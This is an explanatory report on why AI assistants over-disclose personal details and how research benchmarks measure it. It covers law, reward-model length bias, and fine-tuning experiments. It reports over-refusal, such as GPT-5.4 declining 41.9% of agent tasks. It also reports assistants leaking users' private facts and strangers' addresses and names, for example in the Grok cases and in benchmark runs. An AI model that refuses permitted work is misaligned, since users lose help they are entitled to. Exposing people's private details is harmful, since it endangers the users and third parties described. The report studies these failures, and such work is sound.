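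In *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman (2026) objects to treating a record in a filing cabinet like one a company has digitized, linked to a name and put on sale. He notes that Futurism's screenshots credited a data broker with at least some of the home addresses that Grok gave out. He also writes that the major US developers have consistently claimed a right to scrape anything they can call "publicly available". Sherman is campaigning to change the companies' behavior, but his objection identifies a weakness in the exclusion, which depends on where a fact came from, regardless of who receives it next.

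Most state laws limit the data a company collects according to the purposes it has disclosed, so a company with a broad privacy notice can collect a lot. Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2025, is stricter. A company may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the consumer requested, and it may process sensitive data only when strictly necessary for that. Maryland's law solves much of the European problem about purpose because it measures necessity by the consumer's request.

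Under Maryland's rule, the request must come from the person the data describe. The patient asked about Saturday and the dentist requested nothing, so a literal reading would forbid collecting the dentist's data at all. But Maryland also excludes publicly available information, so this conflict seldom arises. The rule works better for the patient's own data, such as a lost job that an assistant stores in its memory.

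The First Amendment limits how much further a state could go. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court set aside damages against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name from a police report. The Court said a state may not punish someone for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public significance unless the punishment is needed to further a state interest of the highest order. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court said that creating and sharing information is speech.

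A state could reply that a dentist's home address has no public significance and that a chatbot's output isn't protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that chatbot output was protected speech, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. No court has settled either argument in a case about over-answering.

Most states also let people sue over publicity given to private facts. This wouldn't help the dentist much, because facts in public records generally don't count as private and telling one patient isn't publicity. Siri Dahl would have a better argument, since Grok publicly posted the legal name she had carefully kept private.

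### The dentist in the EU and in Maryland

| Detail added to an answer about Saturday | In the EU | In Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | Lawful, because the patient needs them | Outside the privacy law if the practice published them |
| Home address from a property register | Probably excessive, but no ruling on such an answer | Outside the law as a government record |
| Divorce from a court file | Probably excessive, and perhaps sensitive data | Outside the law as a government record |
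| Political donation from a public register | Probably excessive, and also needs an exception for sensitive data | Outside the law as a government record |
| Children's school from a newspaper profile | Probably excessive, and the children have rights of their own | Probably outside the law, because the newspaper made it public |

EU law protects the dentist better, but it makes the warning about the roofer's fraud conviction harder to defend. Article 10 of the GDPR allows the processing of data about criminal convictions only under official control or where EU or national law authorizes it with safeguards. If an AI company were treated as leniently as a search engine, it could warn the homeowner and review the matter if the roofer complained. Otherwise, it might need specific permission in national law.

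A 2018 English decision suggests how such a review might go. Two businessmen had asked Google to remove links to pages about their old convictions. The High Court ruled for the one who had shown remorse and whose offense had little bearing on his current business. It ruled against the other, whose conviction for conspiracy to account falsely remained relevant to people who might deal with him. By that reasoning, the roofer's recent fraud against customers could stay in the answer, while the 20-year-old shoplifting conviction probably couldn't. Maryland's privacy law wouldn't prevent an assistant from mentioning either if they both came from public court records.

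## Why do assistants add personal details?

Law and developers' rules describe what an assistant should leave out, but what it includes depends largely on its training and the software around it. Raters may prefer fuller answers, in which case training on their ratings will make answers fuller. Training a model to be proactive may teach it to use any information it can reach. An assistant that can't find what the user asked for may also give other information instead. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and very little of it comes from search answers about real people.

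### Raters and longer answers

When developers train an assistant on ratings, the scores usually come from a reward model, a second model trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. If people choose the longer answer slightly more often, the reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. The assistant then gets a higher score for writing more, whether or not the extra text is useful.

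*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews early findings on this problem from 2024. Singhal and colleagues found that the answers people chose were disproportionately long, which could lead reward models to treat length as quality. Eisenstein and colleagues found that training on ratings greatly amplified a slight skew toward length in the data. Li and colleagues found that adjusting crowdsourced votes for length substantially changed the models' ranking.

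The amplification matters because the raw ratings can favor longer answers only slightly. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. That difference is about three words, too small to explain an added personal detail, such as a sentence about a dentist's divorce, unless training magnifies it.

Newer reward models may not favor padding. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several reward models on school math problems, where padding a correct solution doesn't make it wrong. An older model favored the padded solutions, but state-of-the-art ones could overcorrect and penalize them. But this padding adds words without adding facts, so a reward model that penalizes it might still score an answer higher for including an extra fact.

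Developers also use language models as judges in place of human raters. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared such judges with people in several languages. When the people called two answers a tie but the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, when it should be about 50% if length had no effect. The figure ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Two small models favored long answers slightly less than people did.

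The best evidence on search answers comes from a public voting site. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, let visitors type their own questions, read two anonymous search answers side by side, and vote for one. They collected about 12,000 votes on 13 models in the spring of 2025. To estimate the effect of length, they added it to a standard formula for predicting the winner of a contest:

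$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \beta d)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two models, $d$ is the difference in length between their answers on a normalized scale, and $\beta$ is the effect of length. Miroyan and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 0.334. If two models are equally strong and their answers differ by one unit on this scale, the longer answer should win about 58% of the time.

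That effect is larger than on other sites of this kind. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, found a coefficient of 0.141 and cites 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, a site for general conversation. SciArena puts all answers into a standard format to reduce differences in style, which may account for part of the gap.

A question about Saturday hours is a factual lookup. For factual lookups in Search Arena, the coefficient for answer length fell to 0.156, which means the longer answer would win about 54% of the time. Voters cared less about length when they wanted a single fact, but the models' answers still averaged 168 words.

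Voters also preferred answers with more citations, and citations irrelevant to the claim beside them helped almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). An answer that cites the dentist's website, a property register and a court file may look better researched than one that cites only the website. One of Perplexity's models also won more often with a larger search context (64% of the time against 58%), although a similar change made no significant difference for GPT-4o. Developers who follow the votes therefore have some reason to retrieve more pages, which also brings in more irrelevant facts.

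Models that reason before answering, however, did best overall while citing fewer sources than similar models without reasoning. Miroyan and colleagues saw some of them filter out irrelevant material. So a model can please voters without putting everything it found into the answer.

All of these results are correlations. Longer answers may win because they are better, and some of the extra length may be things like the booking rule. But the pattern is consistent enough to make it likely that human and AI raters prefer fuller answers. It is less clear how much today's commercial training still amplifies that preference. None of these studies looked at facts about third parties. The dentist doesn't rate the answers, so the ratings will reflect harm to the dentist only when the rater cares about it.

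### What the extra text contains

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) compares answers with the shortest text that would be sufficient and counts the extra characters. This is a sensible measure of wordiness, but it gives a home address the same score as an equally long remark about the weather. To connect wordiness with personal details, we also need to know what the extra text contains.

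Poddar and colleagues found that, after the core answer, the largest categories were additional information and irrelevant text. Explanation took up about 11.5% of the text, politeness about 5%, and repetition only about 2%. More than half of the text beyond the core answer added facts or explanation, and most of the rest was irrelevant. Two annotators who marked the same 50 answers agreed reasonably well, and disagreed most about what counted as repetition.

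Poddar and colleagues also compared the models' answers with reference answers. For questions that people had typed into Google, the reference answers averaged 27 tokens and GPT-4o mini's averaged 142. Older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 kept closer to the minimal answer, while newer ones such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 added more information and explanation. Models from the same family showed similar tendencies regardless of size, which suggests that the tendencies come from training. This fits the account based on ratings, but the newer models also had different training data, so the comparison can't show that ratings are the cause.

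Training on example answers may not easily undo the habit, either. Poddar and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, one of the wordiest models, on answers to two of their question sets, and its answers became about 25% longer relative to the reference answers. They thought the extra training might have been too small to change established patterns, or might have interfered with the model's ability to stop. Because this result comes from one small model, it is weak evidence for a general rule.

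Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Over-Answer*, took 363 questions about chip design languages from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They paired the human answer each questioner had accepted with an answer from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 or Qwen3.5. Nineteen hardware engineers then judged the pairs.

| Judgment | Accepted human answer | Model's answer |
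|---|---|---|
| Redundant core answer | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| Unnecessary background or summary | 5.8% | 69.1% |
| More readable of the two | 35.1% | 58.3% |

The engineers noticed the extra text, yet they more often found the model's answer better to read. If people who train models make similar judgments, a redundant answer can earn a good rating. But Hu and colleagues attribute the preference to fluent, organized writing, so the engineers may not have liked the extra text itself. They might have preferred a shorter answer with the same layout.

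The longer answers weren't more complete. In 49% of cases, the model's answer left out part of the accepted one. Much of the redundancy came from offering several solutions where the human expert had chosen one. Grok did something similar when it gave Futurism's testers the addresses of several people with similar names. Offering alternatives is a natural way to hedge and does little harm when they are pieces of code, but each extra address discloses another person's personal details.

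The design has two weaknesses. The engineers could see which answer came from a model, so their expectations may have affected their judgments, and only one engineer judged most of the questions. A second person who checked a subset agreed with the first about 91% of the time. The accepted answers were also written by people with little reason to type more than necessary, which makes them a demanding standard.

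Someone who labels training data may not regard an extra fact as a fault. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) studied how well models can describe their own behavior. In one experiment, they had a model grade answers for verbosity from 0 to 4 and compared its grades with human labels from HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated answers. One answer gave the chemical symbol requested, then added facts about silicon, such as its atomic number and uses. The model graded this answer 3, but the human label was 2, the middle of the scale.

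After seeing that it had disagreed with the label, the model concluded that relevant extra facts "enrich the answer". Meanwhile, a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, was rewriting the grading instructions to match the labels better. In one run, its final version allowed a grade of 3 or 4 only if the grader found the same information stated at least twice. Under that rule, an answer that gives the dentist's hours, divorce and children's school would get a 2, because it states each fact only once.

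This example is one label on one answer about an element, and nobody asked the labeler why they chose it. The idea that extra facts do no harm came from the models. The example still illustrates how a grading rule can go wrong. Repetition is easy to check, so a rule against verbosity can turn into a rule against repetition, and a personal detail that appears only once passes.

### Leaving things out

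A model may also add material because it is bad at leaving things out, even when the user has narrowed the question. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested this with 1,024 questions built from physics, biology and history textbooks. Each question asked for one kind of explanation where several were true. For example, if a student asks only for the economic reasons for the fall of Rome, an answer that also covers the military ones goes beyond the request.

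Kim and Kim measured recall, the share of the requested explanations that appear in the answer, and precision, the share of the explanations in the answer that the user requested. An answer that covered every available explanation would have a precision of about 41%.

When GPT-5 answered from memory, it had a recall of 69% and a precision of 40%, so it was no more selective than an answer that covered everything. When Kim and Kim gave it documents containing only the facts it needed, its answers became half as long and precision rose to 49%. They call such gains in selectivity minimal, though nine points seems a little better than that. But about half of the explanations in the shorter answers were still outside the request, so shortening an answer doesn't guarantee that the unrequested parts are removed.

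In another condition, the documents contained equal amounts of requested and unrequested material, as a newspaper profile might give both a dentist's opening hours and the school the dentist's children attend. Precision fell from 48% to 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 49% to 46% for GPT-5. GPT-5 was slightly less precise at high reasoning effort than at low.

This is fairly strong evidence that models include requested material more reliably than they exclude the rest. A model graded the answers and agreed with human annotators on 83% of individual decisions. Kim and Kim didn't test human experts, who might also mention the barbarians when asked about Roman inflation.

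Assistants could find personal details easier to leave out than the military history of Rome, because developers train them to be careful with home addresses but not with ancient history. But a person's divorce or school may not seem dangerous enough to prompt the same care. We can't tell from the textbook questions which effect is stronger.

### Training for proactive help

*Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) reports the most carefully controlled experiment, which concerns assistants that act for a user. It tested whether training a model to be more helpful could make it worse at judging what to share, even if the training examples contained no privacy violations.

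Researchers used GPT-4o mini to create 3,000 requests to an office assistant, about matters such as scheduling and finding documents. Each request came with two replies meant to solve the task equally well. In one, the assistant used whatever emails, files and other accessible information it judged relevant. In the other, it did what the user had asked but sought permission before using information from elsewhere.

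In one example, a user asks for a reminder of their last appointment. A proactive assistant and a cautious one both give the doctor's name, the date and the time. The proactive assistant adds that the user had been discussing back pain and that it has found some articles on the subject. The cautious one asks whether the user needs anything else related to the appointment. The proactive assistant's addition is mild and perhaps welcome over-answering, because only the patient sees it.

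Goel and colleagues then fine-tuned each copy of the same models on one of the two sets of replies. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They tested the fine-tuned models on PrivacyLens, in which an assistant that has seen private information must decide what to pass on. None of the PrivacyLens scenarios came from the training data.

Models trained on the proactive replies lost 70.2% of their accuracy on average, and GPT-4o mini lost 98.1%. These losses are relative, so a fall from 90% to 27% accuracy counts as a 70% loss. Models trained on the cautious replies lost less than 1.5%. On CIMemories, a test of whether an assistant misuses facts stored in its memory, the proactive models lost 15%.

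The comparison with the cautious models makes the result persuasive. Fine-tuning can damage abilities that have nothing to do with the new examples, so without that comparison, the proactive models' drop in accuracy might have been a general effect of the extra training. But the cautious models were trained on the same requests in the same way, and they kept almost all of their accuracy. The damage must therefore come from something in the proactive replies. The most likely cause is the habit of using whatever information is available, but the proactive reply in the example is also longer, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of using more information from that of writing more text.

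Goel and colleagues repeated the test with existing collections of training data.

| Training examples | Relative loss of accuracy on PrivacyLens |
|---|---|
| Office tasks, using any accessible information | 70.2% on average |
| Office tasks, asking first | Less than 1.5% |
| Empathetic conversations | 24.3% for GPT-4o mini, 20.4% for GPT-4.1 mini |
| Code that prints its internal variables | 20.2% for GPT-4o mini, 18.8% for GPT-4.1 mini |
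| Customer support | 17.1% for GPT-4o mini, 18.9% for GPT-4.1 mini |
| School math problems | 1.7% |

The strangest data is the code, which contains no people, only programs that log what they are doing. Goel and colleagues suspect that the models learned to display anything they could access, and carried that over from variables to private facts. Their guess would explain why such different data had similar effects.

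Ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the problem. The models trained on empathetic conversations and customer support lost about a fifth of their accuracy on PrivacyLens, but their scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2%, and their scores on a test of common sense held steady or improved. Goel and colleagues don't report these comparisons for training on office replies, which did the most damage.

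In one of their sample outputs, a user named Sharon wants a message asking her team lead for a different project. The assistant's memory includes the suspension of her professional license. The original GPT-4.1 mentioned changes in her schedule and her professional development. The proactive version brought up "the licensing situation", which her team lead may not have known about.

Sharon is both the user and the person whose information is exposed. Some PrivacyLens scenarios involve other people, such as a bank manager whose assistant might reveal a customer's balance in a message to the manager's son. In these tests, the assistant passes on private information that it holds for its user. The dentist's assistant does nearly the opposite when it brings a stranger's public records to the user. A habit of treating all accessible information as usable could plausibly cause both behaviors, but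 the experiment measured only the sharing of private information.

It also doesn't prove that commercial training has this effect. Goel and colleagues trained six models that are now old, using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Companies train on far more varied material, add training on ratings, and may include examples that teach discretion. Goel and colleagues note that other training methods could have the same effect, but they didn't test any. When they put up to 256 examples of proactive help in the prompt instead of training on them, they found no significant loss of privacy.

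The result is more directly relevant to businesses that adapt a model for their own use. A directory of dental practices, for example, might fine-tune an assistant on its customer support chats, see that the usual safety scores haven't changed, and release it. The result is strong evidence of a real risk in that situation, but it is suggestive at best as an explanation of what Grok or ChatGPT adds to a search answer.

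### When the assistant can't find what it needs

If the practice's website is down, an assistant could report that, or it could keep looking and return with whatever it finds. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents simple tasks and then simulated ordinary errors, such as a missing page. A related category in their results covers cases where an agent collects public or semi-public information about a third party and shows it, unrequested, to the user. Examples include personal email addresses, details from résumés, and contact information buried in a code repository's records.

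Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 inside four agent programs, which give the model tools and manage its work. They counted only cases of medium or high severity.

| Agent program | Missing page, 120 runs each | Site refusing repeated requests, 18 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| HAL Generalist Agent | 13 cases | 2 cases |
| Magentic-One | 2 cases | 3 cases |
| Claw Code | 0 cases | 0 cases |
| OpenAI Codex | 0 cases | 0 cases |

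There were 15 such disclosures in 480 runs with a missing page (about 3%) and 5 in 72 runs with a site that refused requests (about 7%). The errors seem to make these disclosures more likely. In 406 successful runs without a simulated error, the same grading method found only one problem of any kind of medium or high severity, so at most one could have been a disclosure like these.

The program around the model made a large difference. All four programs used GPT-5, but HAL accounted for 15 of the 20 cases and two of the others for none. If this pattern holds more widely, an assistant's tendency to bring back stray details depends on both the model's training and how developers let the assistant search. But 20 cases are too few for precise comparisons, especially in the columns with 18 runs.

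Some of the 20 may have been useful. In the runs with a missing page, the user wanted an analysis of data on a researcher's personal website. If the data is gone, the researcher's email address could help the user get it, much as the booking rule helps the patient. Jha and colleagues gave a low severity rating to public contact details shown only to the user, so the clearest examples are not in the count. But an agent that found the address in obscure records could get a higher rating even if the user was glad to have it. The count is therefore an imprecise measure of unrequested personal details.

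A third web task is closer to the dentist example, because the page loaded but lacked part of what the user wanted. The agents added no unrequested personal details in 72 runs. But the prompts were about a software release, so the agents were less likely to come across anyone's personal information. Nobody has tested a page about a dentist's practice that loads without the Saturday hours.

### The missing link to real search answers

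No published study appears to have tested whether any of these causes produced the search answers that journalists and victims have reported, though each could explain some of them. When Futurism asked Grok for addresses, Grok also gave phone numbers and relatives. Training that rewarded fuller answers could explain this, but so could summarizing people-search pages, which tend to list relatives and phone numbers next to an address. In that case, the problem would be more the choice of sources and the failure to leave out details nobody requested than a learned tendency to give long answers.

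Siri Dahl's case is just as hard to explain. Grok may have added her legal name and birthdate because fuller answers had earned better ratings, because it read a question about her name too broadly, or because it used every fact it had. The published answer would look the same whichever explanation is right. Meta's product itself suggested the question about the child in the car, so part of the explanation must be the feature's design rather than how the model answers.

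Some of this would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could show raters two search answers that are identical except for one personal detail about a volunteer, and see which they prefer. If raters reliably marked down the version with the detail, the explanation based on ratings would be much weaker for cases like the dentist's. Researchers could also give an open model the same questions and web pages before and after it is trained on ratings, and count the details each version adds. Using fixed pages would remove the variation between searches that Jiang and colleagues found in ChatGPT. Only the companies could run this second test on their own products, because outsiders don't have access to the earlier versions of the models.

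## How is over-disclosure measured, and how much of it do models show?

Over-disclosure means revealing personal information that a task doesn't need or that the setting doesn't permit. Models have done this often in most tests since 2023. But most of these tests examine whether an assistant shares its own user's personal information, as in the email to the dentist's practice, rather than whether it reveals information about other people in search answers.

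### The common design

Most of these tests have the same parts. To turn the booking email into a test, a researcher would ask the model to write to the practice and request a Saturday visit, and would give it a store of facts about an invented user, such as a memory file or an inbox. Someone labels each fact in advance as needed (the phone number, the sore tooth) or protected (the lost job, an overdue loan), and may set aside facts that reasonable people would disagree about. A judge then checks which facts are in the finished email, using a simple text search, a second language model, or both.

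The leakage rate can be the share of cases in which the model reveals at least one protected fact, or the share of all protected facts it reveals. Completeness is the share of needed facts the model includes. Low completeness is a sign of under-disclosure, which is withholding information the task needs, including by refusing to answer. Some researchers also report leakage for just the cases in which the model did the task.

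Suppose a test has ten emails, each with four needed facts and four protected ones, and a model includes the needed facts in every email it writes.

| What the model does | Emails with a leak | Protected facts leaked | Completeness | Leakage among emails written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses all ten | 0% | 0% | 0% | No emails to count |
| Writes all ten, leaks one fact in each of two | 20% | 5% | 100% | 20% |
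| Refuses six, writes four, leaks one fact in each of two | 20% | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| Writes all ten and includes every fact | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If models are scored only on how many emails leak personal details, a model that refuses every request gets the best score, even though it makes no appointments. A model that refuses six of ten emails and leaks in two of the four it writes ties with a model that writes all ten and leaks in two.

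Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, found a real example of this among computer-use agents, which operate a user's apps on the user's behalf. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 13.7%, which looks fairly close. But GPT-5.4 refused 41.9% of the tasks and Opus only 1.7%. To correct for this, Goel and Gurevych divide the leakage rate $L$ by the share of tasks that the agent attempted, where $R$ is the share it refused:

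$$L_{\text{attempted}} = \frac{L}{1 - R}$$

This gives 32.4% for GPT-5.4 and 14.0% for Opus. Opus was mostly choosing what to share, while much of GPT-5.4's low rate came from not doing the work.

Measured over-disclosure also depends on whether a study counts cases or facts. *CI-Work*, a test of office assistants by Fu, Qin and colleagues, raised the number of needed and protected facts from one each to 12 each. GPT-5 then leaked protected facts in more of the cases but revealed a smaller share of them. Someone could quote the first rate to argue that longer inboxes are dangerous, or the second to argue the opposite.

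### Two early tests

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called ConfAIde. In its hardest task, a model reads the transcript of an invented meeting. Three people discuss something that a colleague mustn't know they have talked about, such as a surprise party or worries about the colleague's health. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague then joins, and the model has to write a summary for all attendees.

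GPT-4 leaked the secret in 39% of its transcript summaries and ChatGPT in 57%, even though the prompt included an instruction to protect privacy. GPT-4 also left out the public fact 10% of the time. The test used only 20 transcripts, with ten runs for each. If a transcript counts as a failure when GPT-4 leaked the secret in any of the ten runs, its failure rate is 80%.

*Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that three newer models, GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models, can complete this task without leaking any secrets. The people in the meeting say outright that the matter is secret, so the right choice is fairly easy to see. An assistant that finds a divorce in a court file gets no such instruction to leave it out of an answer about opening hours.

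*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which Goel and colleagues used to evaluate their fine-tuned models, tests whether models' behavior matches their answers to questions about privacy. It uses 493 disclosures that would break a US privacy norm, drawn from laws, research about vulnerable groups, and suggestions from crowdworkers. In one scenario, an assistant writing to John's manager has seen in John's calendar that he is meeting a recruiter. Each model first answered whether sharing such a fact would be acceptable, then wrote the message.

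GPT-4 answered 98% of these questions correctly but leaked in 26% of its messages. So a model that can identify a fact as inappropriate to share may still include it, and teaching models more about privacy norms may not be enough. The result also supports the earlier doubt about whether asking a model which facts a patient would want to hear can diagnose over-answering.

Zephyr, a small model, is another example of why leak rates should be reported alongside a measure that accounts for helpfulness. When instructed to protect privacy, Zephyr leaked in 19% of its messages, the lowest rate of the nine models. But among messages that a judge model rated as helpful, it leaked in 35%, compared with 26% for GPT-4.

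### Facts stored in memory

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants with persistent memory, using ten invented users with about 147 facts each, on matters such as money, health and legal trouble. Each user had about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. A fact needed for one task could be inappropriate to share in another. In an average task, about 7 of the user's facts were needed, about 84 were inappropriate to share, and the rest were too ambiguous to count.

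| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The 69% doesn't mean that Qwen3 leaked in two thirds of its messages. Mireshghallah and colleagues counted a fact as leaked if the model revealed it even once, in any task that ruled it out, over five runs of every task. If a fact has the same probability $p$ of leaking in each message, and the messages are independent, the probability that it leaks at least once in $n$ messages is

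$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The average fact was out of place in about 26 tasks, so it had about 130 chances to leak over five runs. Even if $p$ were 1%, the probability of the fact leaking at least once would be about 73%.

GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the facts with one task and 9.6% over 40 tasks. That rose to 25.1% when it ran each prompt five times, because it leaked different facts when it received the same prompt again. The lowest figure is the relevant one for someone who uses an assistant for a single email, but someone who lets it write all their correspondence for years has more reason to worry about the highest.

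GPT-5 was better at choosing which subject to discuss than which details to share. In messages to a financial aid office, it shared about 82% of the financial facts the office needed but revealed 14% of the financial facts it should have withheld. Other leaks are harder to understand, such as a message that gave an employer's benefits coordinator the case number of the user's divorce and another that told a landlord the user's nursing license had been suspended.

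### Office assistants and computer-use agents

Fu and colleagues tested models on 125 invented workplace cases. In one, a data scientist asks the department head for a bigger computing budget. The assistant finds usage statistics that support the request, along with a record of how long the staff played video games while the system was down. The share of cases with a leak, such as mentioning the video games, ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. But DeepSeek-R1 conveyed only 53% of the needed facts, so its low leak rate is partly due to leaving out information in general. GPT-5 conveyed 93%, about as much as Grok-3, and leaked in 27.8% of cases.

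Fu and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with well-meant user instructions that could lead it to disclose more. When the instructions stressed that the message should be thorough and concrete, GPT-5 leaked more and conveyed slightly less of what the recipient needed. When the user listed sources for it to draw on without first checking them for sensitive information, the share of cases with a leak nearly doubled. Asking for thoroughness is ordinary, and some products may include such a request in their own instructions.

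Goel and Gurevych report the highest rates, using a test called AgentCIBench. They gave 15 agents everyday requests along with the contents of an invented user's calendar, messages, to-do list and other apps. Twelve of the 15 leaked information in more than half of the 117 scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. In a version where the agents operated the apps themselves, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a colleague a quick update on the remaining items on a to-do list. It sent the colleague all 12 items, including those about the plumber, the vet and the dry cleaner.

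Goel and Gurevych call the test a stress test and warn against reading these rates as estimates of leakage in real use. A search program repeatedly altered the scenarios and favored those in which other, openly available models completed the task and leaked something. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it guarantees a high rate. The differences between agents are more informative because all 15 faced the same scenarios. Among the agents that completed more than three quarters of the tasks, leakage on attempted tasks ranged from 14.0% for Opus to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an agent that is good at the tasks may or may not be discreet.

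### Disclosure through clicks

An agent can also reveal personal details without writing them down. In *SPILLAGE*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran 1,080 trials on the live Amazon and eBay sites. In their running example, a user who wants glucose test strips has also told the agent about a divorce. The agent could type "recently divorced" into the search box or click on a product labeled for divorce parties, and the shop can record either action.

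Roh and colleagues' headline finding is that agents overshared five times as often through actions as through text. That ratio comes from one combination, GPT-4o running in a program called Browser-Use on Amazon, where 905 actions and 182 pieces of text referred directly to an irrelevant fact. On eBay, the same model and program overshared more through text, with 58 pieces of text and 28 actions. The fivefold figure also leaves out hints, such as a search for products for a "single mom". With hints included, the Amazon totals are 950 actions and 507 pieces of text, a ratio of less than two to one.

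The counts also treat all irrelevant facts alike, so a preference for Bluetooth devices weighs as much as a divorce. Still, GPT-4o's direct references appeared more often in actions than in text in three of the four combinations of site and program that Roh and colleagues tabulate. A judge that reads only an agent's messages would miss these clicks. That matters little for a search answer, which is text, but more for an assistant that books a dentist's appointment through a website.

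### Models released in late 2026

Most of the models in these tests are now old. The newest results are from *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), which tested models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Its 265 scenarios involve teams that share an assistant, for example to assign work or decide whether a patient can leave the hospital. The assistant first summarizes the relevant facts, then makes the decision using only that summary. These are the results when a single assistant had access to everything and strict instructions to protect privacy.

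| Model | Protected facts in the summary | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 97.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 97.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 43.0% | 94.6% |

Completeness is much higher than in CIMemories, but the models still included between a fifth and two fifths of the information they should have left out. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Gupta and colleagues counted a fact if it appeared in the working summary in any of three runs. The recipient may never see that summary, and a model could still leave the private fact out of the final message.

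The breakdown by type of fact is more useful for thinking about search answers. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never included personal facts that had nothing to do with the task (0.2%). It included 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant to the decision but weren't, and 35.7% of the private details attached to a needed fact, such as the medical appointment that explains why an employee is busy at ten.

If search answers work the same way, a good model looking up a dentist's opening hours would easily leave out a divorce it found in a court file. It would be more likely to disclose too much if the practice's own page said it was closed this Saturday while the dentist recovered from surgery. This is a guess based on a different setting, but researchers could test it.

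### Whether privacy instructions help

Tests show mixed results on how well it works to tell a model to be discreet. For CIMemories, Mireshghallah and colleagues tried several wordings with GPT-5. Telling it to include only what was necessary reduced leaks but also made its responses less complete. They conclude that models overgeneralize such instructions and tend to share everything or nothing, when the task requires choosing which facts to share.

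Fu and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-5. An instruction to withhold sensitive information cut the share of cases with a leak from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it also cut the share of needed facts that the model conveyed from 93% to 81%. In a test by Roh and colleagues, a warning against using irrelevant information raised the oversharing rate from 58.9% to 86.0%. The test included only 13 invented users, so the size of the increase means little.

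Goel and Gurevych, however, found large gains from one of their prompts, which made the agent name the recipient and what would be appropriate to tell that person before it wrote anything. Averaged over three models, leakage on attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, while the share of completed tasks rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The prompt may work better because it asks for a judgment about a particular person instead of general caution. But Fu and colleagues also tried a prompt that made GPT-5 reason about the sender and recipient, and it did only slightly better than the simple instruction. The gains may also be larger because Goel and Gurevych's scenarios were selected for making agents leak without such a prompt, which left more room for improvement.

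### Who decides what counts as a leak

Nearly all of these users are invented. This protects real people and lets researchers know exactly which facts the model has, but it also makes the profiles unusual. CIMemories built each profile around three events, such as an affair or a promotion, and generated facts about each event in nine areas of life. An ordinary user's memory probably has fewer sensitive facts and more dull ones. The messages also have no real recipients, so researchers don't find out whether a leak would have hurt anyone.

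Measuring over-disclosure also requires deciding which facts are protected. For CIMemories, GPT-5 labeled the facts from the perspectives of three kinds of people, from very private to unconcerned, and Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the labels on which all three agreed. This excludes most arguable cases, which makes the remaining leaks more convincing. But they didn't collect human labels of their own, relying instead on earlier findings that models label privacy much as people do, or more cautiously. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and it may have had an advantage because it had helped label the facts.

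CI-Work and PiSAs both label whether a fact is appropriate for the task. Human annotators agreed with 82.5% to 95% of the labels in CI-Work and 86.5% of those in PiSAs. That is good agreement for a question about social norms, but a person might still dispute roughly one in seven PiSAs labels. PrivacyLens covers only US norms, so a model could pass it and still offend people in other countries.

The judges also make mistakes. The PrivacyLens judge was right about 92% of the time on a sample that people had checked. Such errors matter little when a model leaks in a third of its messages, but they can badly distort a low rate. Suppose a model leaks in 2% of its answers, and the judge misclassifies 8% of the leaks and 8% of the clean answers. The judge would report a leakage rate of almost 10%, and most of the leaks it reported would be false alarms.

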